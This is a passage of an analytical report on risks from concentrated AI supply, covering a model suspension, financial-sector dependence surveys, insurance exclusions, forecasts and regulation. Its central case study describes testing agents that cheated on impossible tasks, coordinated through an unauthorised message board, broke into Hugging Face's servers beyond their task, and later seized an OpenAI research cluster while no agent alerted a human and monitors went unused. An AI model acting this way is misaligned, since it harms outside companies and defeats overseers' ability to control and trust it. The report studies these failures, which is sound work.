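Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, who ran the Bank of Canada during the 2008 financial crisis, compared the suspension with that crisis. In both cases, people around the world lost a service because of a decision made in one country, and their governments could not reverse it. But the collapse of Lehman Brothers made lenders doubt other banks within hours, whereas the suspension did not stop anyone from using Opus 4.8. The suspension's effect on trust is likely to be slower. Foreign customers now know that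 a similar order could reach any American model, including the one they keep as a backup.

The losses would probably have been much larger if the order had covered all of Anthropic's models, or if it had come after hospitals and banks had spent a year building Fable 5 into their work. Neither the government's legal power nor Anthropic's difficulty in checking nationality depended on how long the models had been in use. The suspension is therefore better evidence of how suddenly a model can become unavailable than of how well people can cope without it.

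It also showed an advantage of central control, since Anthropic could withdraw a model worldwide on the day it was told to.

Part of the dispute arose because developers and governments had no agreed way to judge how serious a bypass is. Anthropic has since begun drafting a scoring system with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would rate a bypass on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would have scored low on the first criterion.

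### Many copies acting together

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI was testing how well the agents could hack. The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a program with a known flaw to exploit. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone and without internet access. To measure their full ability, OpenAI left out several safeguards that it applies for customers.

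Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered they could leave notes for one another in a software service they all used. The notes grew into a message board, and 93% of the tasks discussed there were among the 198 unsolved ones.

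The best account of what the agents did is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two researchers at METR, which evaluates AI models, and one at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The researchers found that about 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

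The agents carried out the attack mainly to learn how the test was scored. They had already worked out the answers that ExploitGym expects, but had concluded from a published paper that the scorer would reject answers obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how answers were obtained, so the agents could have submitted theirs and received full marks. Hundreds of agents acted on the same mistaken belief, and the attack did not raise their scores.

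That is a common-cause failure in reasoning, which is less surprising given that copies of a model share whatever it learned in training. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. Most of the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. OpenAI later found that cheating and unauthorised communication had both become more serious during one of the training runs used to produce the research model.

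The agents also influenced one another. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. One noted this, then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another stopped because it had no permission to interfere with a real company's systems, but resumed when another agent posted "GO".

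A few agents behaved better. Some left after reading the board, and one vetoed a proposal to email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, because it considered this unwanted contact or manipulation. But no agent alerted a human. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning and found only three to six cases in which an agent considered doing so.

If each of the 700 agents had independently had a 1% chance of alerting somebody, the probability that none would do so would have been less than one in a thousand. None did, so either each agent's chance was far below 1% or their decisions were closely linked. Either would make a large group of copies less likely to contain a whistleblower. Some agents saw no way to reach a person, which may partly explain the silence, and developers could give future agents a way to do so.

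The agents' own organisation was also fairly centralised. A few agents assigned work to the others, and one sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running simultaneously, including all 11 that Wijk and colleagues identified as the attack's main coordinators. Activity then fell sharply. The investigators do not know why the agents stopped, so luck may have been one of the main limits on the harm.

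By then, according to OpenAI's technical report, the agents had run commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, copied four private collections of code, and obtained passwords and keys for several internal systems. They had also misused the accounts of customers at two other companies.

Other developers download models and software from Hugging Face, so if the agents had altered a popular model, the change could have reached thousands of organisations. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. Nothing in the investigators' account suggests that the agents wanted to alter them; the agents were looking for information about a test.

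### How the break-in came to light

OpenAI was the only organisation that could stop the agents, and its staff had several chances to do so before the attack.

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet | The leaders who handled the alarm in July did not know what it meant |
| 27 June | A security alert led OpenAI's staff to the ExploitGym test | The staff on call advised that the test need not stop |
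| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI found that agents had taken control of the shared service | It rebuilt the service and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 13 July | Hugging Face had detected the intrusion | It cut off the agents' access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face still did not know whose AI was responsible | It told the public about the attack |
| 17 July | OpenAI read about the attack | It asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was safe |
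| 19 July | A new alert showed unusual activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face's credentials among the agents' files | It told Hugging Face |

OpenAI (2026) announced its involvement on 21 July, about eight weeks after its staff first saw warning signs and ten days after the agents got into Hugging Face's systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stresses that the company failed to act on some warnings as well as missing others.

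The alert of 27 June is the most instructive because it shows that the ability to call a halt is little use if staff do not recognise an emergency. Staff had traced the activity to the right test and knew that agents were using the shared service as a message board. They had the authority to ask for a halt but judged that they did not need one.

OpenAI normally uses other AI models to read its models' written reasoning and look for misconduct, but these monitors were not running on the tests involved. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is probably true, because many agents stated their plans openly, but the comparison favors the current monitoring, which OpenAI improved after the incident and with it in mind.

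Hugging Face itself detected the intrusion by using AI to sort through its security alerts. It then tried to use leading commercial models to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. It finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own computers. The safeguards of a few developers thus hampered the victim but not the attackers, which were running without the usual safeguards.

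Problems at OpenAI continued after the agents were cut off from Hugging Face. By 19 July, agents had gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. In a separate test the same day, copies of a different internal model found material that the earlier agents had left in shared storage and used it to regain control of the service OpenAI had rebuilt. Switching to another model does not help much if the new model can use what the old one left behind.

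### What case reports can show

One well-documented case now shows that isolated agents can secretly join forces. Researchers previously relied on hypothetical examples when they argued about this. Wijk and colleagues also mention reports that other companies' agents improvised message boards, so the behaviour is probably not peculiar to OpenAI.

Estimating how often such incidents happen would require knowing how many opportunities there were for them. Outsiders know about the faulty update of April 2025 and the edit to Grok, but they cannot count the updates that went well or the employees who could have made a similar edit and did not.

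Outsiders also know only about the incidents that somebody disclosed. OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic could hardly have concealed the first three, because users saw the effects. In the fourth, the victim disclosed the incident before the company responsible knew it was involved. No outside victim published an account of the earlier episodes inside OpenAI, in May and June. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI first described the message board publicly on 5 August. If the agents had never reached Hugging Face, the public might never have heard of it.

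Secrecy makes people underestimate how often control fails and overestimate how dangerous each failure is. Suppose that every incident of this kind has the same unknown chance of becoming a catastrophe. None of these four did, but with 95% confidence that only rules out a chance above 53% per incident. Now suppose that another 36 incidents happened in secret. A catastrophe would be very hard to hide, so none of those can have become one either, and the upper limit for all 40 falls to about 7% per incident.

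Neither figure is much use for predicting the future, because the systems are changing. An average would not accurately describe either the flattering model of 2025, which could only talk to people, or the agents of 2026, which could break into a company's servers.

Another limitation is that xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic each supplied most of the evidence about their own incident. Of the four accounts, only the investigation by Wijk and colleagues had substantial outside scrutiny, and OpenAI set its scope and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators say that OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They also say they worried that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outside investigators, and that this influenced some drafting decisions, though they stand by their findings.

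The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on AI agents to analyse it. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators found no case of it lying to them, but they were not confident they would have noticed. A model from another developer would have been more independent, although similar models may share blind spots.

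The investigation also left some of the most important questions unanswered. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to establish whether agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, whether particular training caused the behaviour, and whether the developer's remedies would work. All three questions were outside the scope that OpenAI agreed to.

Not all of the reasons these four incidents stayed small will apply to the next one. The flattery was obvious, the edit to Grok was clumsy, Fable 5 was three days old, and many of the agents stopped for reasons nobody has explained. The two faults that users could see were gone within days, while the agents' unauthorised message boards, which only OpenAI could have seen, went on for more than two months.

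## Surveys, loss models and forecasts

The cost of the next incident will depend partly on how many organisations rely on the model involved and what they use it for. Surveys can measure that reliance roughly. Insurers use loss models to estimate the cost of hypothetical disasters, and forecasters estimate how likely the worst ones are.

### What British financial firms report

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports a survey of 118 firms, 50 of them UK banks, by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority. They asked each firm to name its top three outside providers of cloud computing, of models and of data. The three cloud providers named most often received 73% of the mentions in their category, and the top three model providers received 44%.

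Firms answered a new edition of the survey in July 2026, and the regulators published the results in October. *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, puts the top three providers' share at 79% for cloud and 54% for access to models. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) adds figures for "high-materiality" systems, the ones that matter most to a firm's decisions, customers or finances.

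| | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 58% | 75% | 86% |
| AI systems supplied from outside | 17% | 33% | 39% |
| High-materiality AI systems supplied from outside | Not given | 35% | 53% |
| Top three's share of cloud suppliers named | Above 73% | 73% | 79% |
| Top three's share of model suppliers named | 18% | 44% | 54% |

The trend is less certain than the table suggests. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) points out that the regulators changed the scope of the questions and that a different set of firms responded. The new survey had 196 respondents, but most of its detailed findings come from the 105 that completed it in full. Some of the rise from 44% to 54% may reflect changes in who answered and what counted as a model supplier. The rise since 2022 is probably real, because firms answered that year's survey before ChatGPT existed, and few companies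 can build the kind of model that many firms now buy.

The share of mentions also doesn't measure how much work each supplier does. A bank that sends 99% of its requests to one company and the rest to two others mentions each company once. If every firm in 2024 had named three model suppliers, the 44% would mean that the average firm named 1.3 of the top three. That could happen if 44% of firms used all three and the rest used none, or if every firm used at least one. A failure of all three could therefore affect anywhere from 44% to 100% of firms.

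In 2026 firms rated only about 7% of their AI systems as high-materiality, down from 16% in 2024, although the number of such systems had grown. According to Lewis Silkin, the ten firms that reported the most AI systems had 62% of the high-materiality ones, so trouble at a supplier those ten shared would do far more damage than trouble at one used by a hundred small lenders. Some 80% of respondents had deployed agents, but only 2% gave any agent broad autonomy, and fewer than 10% had or planned agents that could execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers. People at these firms therefore still make most of the decisions through which a faulty model could do sudden damage.

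A wider survey suggests that financial firms outside Britain share suppliers too. The Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that 76% of financial companies used OpenAI's models, 57% used Google's and 35% used Anthropic's. The study drew on 628 institutions, vendors and regulators in 151 jurisdictions (Prabhudesai, *FinTech firms lead as AI becomes mainstream in finance*, 2026). The shares overlap because many companies use several models, and at least 33% must use both OpenAI's and Google's.

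### Where the 88% figure comes from

Three companies served an estimated 88% of business use of language models through APIs in late 2025. This widely repeated figure is the sum of their shares in a report by Menlo Ventures (2025), a venture-capital firm. According to Aigazine, Menlo surveyed about 500 US executives and put Anthropic's share at 40%, OpenAI's at 27% and Google's at 21%.

Menlo has a financial interest in the result because it has invested in Anthropic through several funding rounds, as TechBriefly (2025) noted when an earlier Menlo survey also put Anthropic first. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), another venture firm, has invested in OpenAI, and its survey of large companies put OpenAI first, with about 56% of spending. Both firms could have got these results without doing anything improper, since a survey of people who build software will favour the model programmers like best.

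| Source | Sample | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures, mid-2025 | About 150 technical leaders | 25% | 32% | 20% | 77% |
| Menlo Ventures, late 2025 | About 500 US executives | 27% | 40% | 21% | 88% |
| Langfuse, September 2025 | Over 20,000 organisations using its software | 55% | 7% | 13% | 76% |

The first row comes from Menlo Ventures' *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (2025). The last comes from Langfuse (2025), which sells a tool for recording applications' requests to models and so counted actual use, though only by its own customers. Estimates of Anthropic's share differ by a factor of five, but the same three companies have more than three quarters of the market in all three samples. Their combined share is therefore more trustworthy than their ranking, and Menlo's interest affects the ranking more. "Roughly 75% to 90%, among the businesses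 sampled" would be fairer than 88%.

### Why market share does not measure how hard a supplier is to replace

Suppose provider A handles 60% of an industry's AI requests, but its customers can all switch to another model within an hour. Provider B handles 5%, and its customers need 60 days to replace it because they have to rebuild and retest their software. If A fails permanently, the industry loses the equivalent of 36 minutes of its total AI work. If B does, the loss is 72 hours, 120 times as much, so a regulator who ranked the two by market share would put them in the wrong order.

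The Financial Stability Board (FSB, 2025), which monitors financial risks for the G20 governments, distinguishes between the criticality of a supplier's service, the concentration of the market, and substitutability, meaning how easily customers could use something else. A share of mentions measures only concentration. The FSB also found that authorities were at an early stage of monitoring all three and lacked data and common definitions.

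Evidence on substitutability is thin, and some of it comes from companies that sell help with switching. Cognizant's *AI Foundation platforms and models in banking* cites Andreessen Horowitz's finding that 81% of 100 chief information officers were using or testing at least three model families in 2025, up from 68% a year earlier. Cognizant adds that few have built a system that can exchange one model for another without starting again. It has a commercial interest in building such systems, but the distinction between using several models and being able to swap them is sound. A bank that uses one model for customer service, another for fraud and a third for programming has no ready substitute for any of them.

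British firms reported that many of their cloud suppliers were both highly critical and difficult to replace. They may also struggle to judge whether a substitute model is good enough, because only 24% said they had deep technical knowledge of AI they had bought, compared with 77% for AI they had built. Dependence on critical suppliers was a high or severe concern for 40% of respondents at present and for 63% over the next one to three years. Those answers may partly reflect the news, because the survey opened in July 2026 and closed on the 31st (Berchem 2026, *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*), within weeks of the suspension of Fable 5 and in the month of the attack on Hugging Face.

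The FSB's latest warning is more about cyber attacks than outages. Its chair, Andrew Bailey, wrote to G20 finance ministers in August 2026 that frontier AI could change the speed, scale and economics of cyber attacks and so undermine confidence across the financial system. He asked financial institutions to ensure that their critical suppliers are resilient (FSB, 2026). Seers reported for Reuters that Bailey thought the sector's dependence on a handful of technology companies made such a loss of confidence more likely. He also told firms in the letter to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies". The blogger elmerdata quotes this passage in *AI Is Now a Financial Stability Problem* and observes that no firm can rehearse such an event alone. Bailey did not estimate the likelihood or cost of such a disruption.

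### How a catastrophe model works

Insurers need such estimates before a disaster happens, so they calculate them from scenarios. A catastrophe model has four parts, which analysts developed for hurricanes and earthquakes and later adapted to cyber attacks:

1. The hazard is a set of possible events, each with an estimated chance of happening in a year.
2. The exposure is a list of what each event could reach, such as buildings on a coast or companies that use one cloud provider.
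3. The vulnerability is the share of its value or income that each exposed company would lose.
4. The financial terms determine how much of that loss the insurer pays.

In an invented example, an insurer covers 2,000 firms that all use the same AI model, which has a 1% chance each year of failing for three days. Each firm loses $400,000 a day without the model, so a failure would cost the firms $2.4 billion in total. Each policy excludes the first twelve hours and pays at most $750,000. The remaining two and a half days would cost each firm $1 million, so every firm would reach the limit and the insurer would owe $1.5 billion.

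The insurer's losses average $15 million a year, which it could cover by charging each firm $7,500 plus expenses. The average would be the same if each firm used a different model with the same 1% chance of failing. In that case, about 20 firms would claim in a typical year, and a year with more than 35 claims would occur less than once in 1,000 years, so a reserve of $26 million would almost always be enough. With the shared model, the insurer needs 57 times that amount, all on the same day.

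Only parts of such a calculation can be checked against real events. *Cloud Down*, a 2018 report by the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the modelling company AIR, estimated that losing a leading cloud provider for three to six days would cost US businesses $6.9 billion to $14.7 billion. The CrowdStrike failure, which was shorter for most victims, cost the 500 largest US companies an estimated $5.4 billion, so the modelled losses are at least believable. Even the higher estimate is only about 0.15% of the $10 trillion threshold for a planetary-scale shock.

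### Payments, solar storms and Taiwan's chips

Lloyd's and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies have worked together on much larger scenarios. For each one, they compare the world's expected output over five years with its output if the disaster happens, at three levels of severity. In the October 2023 scenario, attackers disrupt a major payments system, which harms businesses around the world. In the 2025 scenario, a severe solar storm damages power grids and satellites.

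Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips. Boston Consulting Group and the US Semiconductor Industry Association calculated in 2021 that losing Taiwan's contract chip factories alone for a year would cost electronics companies about $490 billion in revenue. Bloomberg Economics estimated in January 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost about $10 trillion, or 10% of world output, and a blockade about half as much.

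| Scenario | Estimated loss | Severity test | Effect on AI supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on payments | $3.5 trillion (from $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion) | Only the worst version passes | Models keep running, but customers may be unable to pay for them |
| Severe solar storm | $2.4 trillion (from $1.2 trillion to $9.1 trillion) | Worst version falls just short | Data centres on damaged grids stop when their backup fuel runs out |
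| One year without Taiwan's chip factories | $490 billion | Fails | Existing models keep running, but new chips become very scarce |
| War over Taiwan | About $10 trillion | Borderline | The same, with a danger of attacks on data centres and cables |

All four could meet the tests of reach and spread across sectors, so most of the results depend on severity. The headline figure for each Lloyd's scenario is a weighted average of its three versions. For the average to be $3.5 trillion, the $16 trillion version can have no more than about 9% of the weight. Even by the modellers' estimates, then, a payments attack on the scale of a planetary shock is an unlikely version of an already unlikely event. Lloyd's put the probability-weighted loss from a solar storm at $17 billion, less than 1% of the headline figure.

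A payments attack would probably do little direct harm to AI supply, because a developer could keep serving customers on credit. But if banks came to rely on one model to detect fraud or approve transactions, attackers could stop payments by disabling that model.

The solar storm is the scenario most likely to take models offline suddenly. The number affected would depend on where the data centres were, since storms induce stronger currents at higher latitudes. Large power transformers can take a year or more to replace, and data centres would have to compete for them with hospitals and waterworks. A developer with sites on several distant grids could keep some service running, though perhaps not enough for everyone.

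Losing Taiwan's chip factories would hurt AI slowly, because chips already in data centres would keep working. Boston Consulting Group estimated that building replacement factories elsewhere would take at least three years. If 5% of existing chips failed each year, about 14% would be gone after three years. In the meantime, developers could not expand and newcomers could hardly start. The companies that already owned the most chips would extend their lead, so control of AI would become more concentrated.

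The two Taiwan estimates differ by a factor of 20 mainly because the $490 billion leaves out carmakers, hospitals and everyone else who needs chips, while the $10 trillion includes sanctions, lost trade and panic in financial markets. Someone could make the chip risk look small or enormous by accurately citing one or the other. The main weakness of scenario models is that the result depends on which disaster the modellers imagined and which losses they counted, even if the arithmetic is careful. None of these scenarios starts with an AI failure, and none compares an economy with three AI suppliers to one with thirty, so they do not show how much of any loss would be due to concentration.

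### Why insurers are excluding AI

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude liabilities involving AI from business policies. WR Berkley's wording would exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions yet. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for much of the US industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

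Other insurers have limited their cover without withdrawing it. QBE offered to pay fines under the EU's AI Act, but only up to 2.5% of a policy's total limit. Chubb agreed to cover some AI risks but not "widespread" incidents, such as a fault in one model that affects many clients at once.

Kevin Kalinich, an executive at the insurance broker Aon, explained the reasoning to the newspaper. He said the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company whose AI agent had gone wrong, but not a mistake by an AI provider that caused 1,000 or 10,000 losses at once. In the invented example above, a $750,000 limit on each policy still left the insurer owing $1.5 billion, because the limit caps each claim but not the number that arrive together. Chubb's exclusion protects the insurer from such simultaneous claims, but it leaves customers uncovered in the event they can least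 afford.

Insurers' caution is better evidence than an opinion poll in one respect, because insurers lose money if they misjudge the risk. But they can exclude a mass failure without believing it is likely, simply because they have hardly any past AI claims from which to calculate a price. They also have other reasons for excluding AI losses, including uncertainty about whom courts will hold responsible when a model makes a mistake. The exclusions are therefore evidence that insurers take simultaneous losses seriously, but they do not show that insurers have measured the risk.

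The withdrawal could make a disaster worse. If insurers do not pay, the losses fall on the companies that used the model, and some of these companies would fail and leave their suppliers and lenders unpaid.

### What forecasters expect

Researchers can ask people to estimate the probability of events that have never happened. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, 89 superforecasters (people with an excellent record of short-range predictions) and 80 specialists spent months exchanging arguments about threats to humanity. The table gives their median estimates for AI. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity.

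| | AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 | AI-caused extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 12% | 3% |

The discussions hardly narrowed the gap. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the institute tried again with eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven who were not. After weeks of debate, the worried group's median estimate for an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Much of the dispute was about how fast AI would change the world, because the groups differed much less about the distant future. The worried group put the chance of AI causing a very bad outcome within a thousand years, defined more broadly than existential catastrophe, at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%.

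In the institute's 2025 study of biological risk, the median expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% once AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most experts expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but tests suggested that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. The experts' estimate fell to 0.4% if models had safeguards and orders for synthetic DNA had to be screened. Safeguards on models are easier to enforce when a few companies run the models on their own servers, which is an argument for concentrated control.

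Researchers can score the tournament's short-range predictions. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups underestimated AI's progress, the superforecasters by more. But when the institute checked in 2025, it found no clear link between participants' accuracy on near-term questions and their estimates of long-term danger, so the scores can't be used to decide whose estimates of catastrophic risk to believe.

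Waiting would not do much to settle which group is right either. The superforecasters gave a 97.87% probability that the world would reach 2100 without an AI catastrophe, and the experts gave 88%. If it does, the evidence would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.11. Someone who had thought the two groups equally reliable would then be 53% confident in the superforecasters' figure.

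None of these forecasting studies asked separately about concentrated control. A forecaster who said 12% might have been thinking of a rogue system, a dictator using a system he controls, or a terrorist using a downloaded copy, and the number of developers affects each of these risks differently. The closest question is in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 2,778 researchers, where 73% said that authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations deserved substantial or extreme concern. The question measured concern about this use of AI, not its probability, and rulers could use AI this way even if many companies supplied it.

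The British regulators did ask separately about dependence on critical suppliers, but they asked about it as a risk to the financial system and did not ask for probabilities. Forecasters could fill the gap by estimating the chance of catastrophe if three companies run nearly all advanced AI in 2035, and the chance if thirty do. If they answered 3% and 2%, they would be attributing one percentage point of the risk to concentration. These forecasts would be as hard to score as the others, but they would show whether forecasters think concentration makes catastrophe more or less likely.

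## Backup systems and outside oversight in practice

Nobody can yet say how likely a mass failure of AI is, but organisations can prepare for one and governments can try to make it less likely. For now, an organisation that loses its AI model can switch to another company's model, go back to an older one, or run a downloaded model itself. Outside oversight depends on new laws, voluntary promises and contracts that developers have written themselves.

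### Backup models

The simplest backup is an account with a second developer. Some companies route their requests through a program that sends them to the second developer's model when the first does not answer. The switch can take seconds if the company has already adapted its instructions to both models and tested the results. A second account protects against an outage at one developer, but not against errors that both models share.

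An older model from the same developer is usually easier to switch to than another developer's model, because it accepts requests in the same form and its faults are better known. Many users of Fable 5 could go back to Opus 4.8 in June 2026. But one company controls both models, so the older one doesn't help if that company fails or a government orders it to stop serving customers. Developers also retire old models to free up chips.

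Open-weight models are the only backup that nobody can switch off remotely. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone with suitable computers can download and run a copy. Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to finish analysing the July attack after commercial models refused to help.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. On its index, which combines many tests, the gap averaged 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For most work, a firm that switched to an open-weight model would lose little, since it would get roughly the quality it had been paying for four months earlier.

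The gap is wider in some fields. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities and about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. A forum post, *How far behind are open models?*, compares public and private benchmarks and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If the same correction applied to Epoch's index, its four-month gap would become nearly eight months. The post cautions that its data are imperfect and that some companies may host open models badly, which would exaggerate the gap.

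Open weights take away a developer's power to refuse service, but customers still need chips to run the model. If a failed provider's customers normally use 100,000 chips and cloud companies have 15,000 to spare, at most 15% of the work can move to those companies, however many firms have downloaded a model.

### A backup that nobody can withdraw

Developers can't recall open weights after release. This makes the weights a good backup, but it also means that a harmful ability discovered later stays available to people who would misuse it, and users can train the safeguards away. If open models stay six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber ability, a hacking ability that first appeared in a closed model in June 2026 would be available to anybody around the turn of the year. Withdrawing the closed model would only delay the spread of that ability.

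A delay still helps if software companies use it to fix the weaknesses that the closed model finds. It would help much less against biological misuse, because developing new vaccines and a worldwide system for screening synthetic DNA orders could take far longer than seven months.

Most backups do not need the most capable model. A hospital that uses AI to draft letters could manage with an open model that is two years old and poor at hacking. Developers could therefore publish models that are good enough for routine work and hold back the most dangerous ones. This compromise will work less well if organisations come to rely on work that only the newest models can do.

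A developer could deposit a model's weights with a second operator that may run them only in an emergency. That would protect customers if the developer went bankrupt or lost its data centres. A government with authority over both companies could still stop both, and the second copy would give thieves another target.

### Rules borrowed from finance

Financial regulators have gone further than most in supervising suppliers that many firms share. In the UK, the Treasury can designate a company as a "critical third party" if its failure could affect many financial firms or markets. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) began overseeing the first four on 13 July 2026, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*. They are the British or Irish arms of Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, and the European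 arm of Amazon Web Services. The UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* confirms the list and allows for more companies to be added.

The four critical third parties must test their resilience, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents, as Tech Monitor explains. The resilience rules apply only to the systemic services they supply to British finance, according to Katten's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System*. Parliament created the regime in 2023. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* says the October 2025 cloud outage, which affected many financial firms, demonstrated the risk.

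The EU's equivalent, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), began to apply in January 2025. It lets three EU financial regulators name critical technology suppliers and supervise them directly, including by examining their governance, risk management and resilience. The regulators named 19 suppliers in November 2025, according to Reuters' *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry* (2025).

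DORA also requires financial firms themselves to keep a register of their technology contracts and plan how they would leave a supplier that supports a critical function. Exit planning comes closer to requiring redundancy than supervision of the supplier does, because a firm can hardly plan to leave without identifying an alternative. These duties can also cover a bank's contract with an AI developer, even if regulators have not designated that developer.

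Neither regime designates companies for developing AI models. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all build models, but the British regulators oversee them as suppliers of cloud and other technology services. OpenAI and Anthropic are not among the four. National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector* lists IBM, Bloomberg, Orange and Tata Consultancy Services among the companies designated under the European regime. These companies supply computing, data, networks and consulting. The rules might apply to a model that a designated cloud company sold to banks as a systemic service. But they are designed to keep services running, and a model can give bad advice without any interruption in service.

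There is a good case for extending regulation beyond the companies that use AI. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, point out that regulators hold a bank responsible for its AI on the assumption that it understands and controls the risks. In practice, the bank may not know the model's weaknesses, and the developer, who does, doesn't know how the bank will use it. Reed and colleagues therefore want regulation to cover the whole supply chain, with each company responsible for what it knows and can prevent. Microsoft funded the research, but there is little reason to suspect bias in its favour, because the proposal would give companies like Microsoft more duties.

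### Laws that reach developers

The European Commission has the strongest formal powers over AI developers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model, ask for its source code and appoint independent experts to help. Where necessary, it can require a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. For non-compliance, it can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

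These powers apply to models on the European market. They are less certain to help with a model that a company uses only internally, such as the research model behind most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of frontier developers when its governor signed a law on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). From 2028, a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent auditor every year. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) explains that the auditor checks whether the company follows its own published safety framework. A company whose framework promises little could therefore pass easily.

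Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Illinois law, and the auditor has no power to stop a model. Penalties are at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Even for the smallest company covered, $3 million is only about 0.6% of annual revenue.

The US federal government relies mainly on voluntary arrangements. A presidential order of 2 June 2026 encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure 30 days' access to a model before release, down from 90 days in earlier drafts (Washington Technology, *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month*, 2026). Outsiders cannot judge how well these reviews work because their framework is confidential. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible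 Innovation (2026) and others asked the president to publish the framework.

On 29 September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists its four layers: internal controls, a team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor, and an independent committee of the company's board. The accord seems to have no legal force. Trump later announced a federal task force, but nothing published by early October gave it a role in enforcing the accord, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*.

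The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Such coordination is one way to avoid the danger of each developer acting alone, but it may break competition law. Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development.

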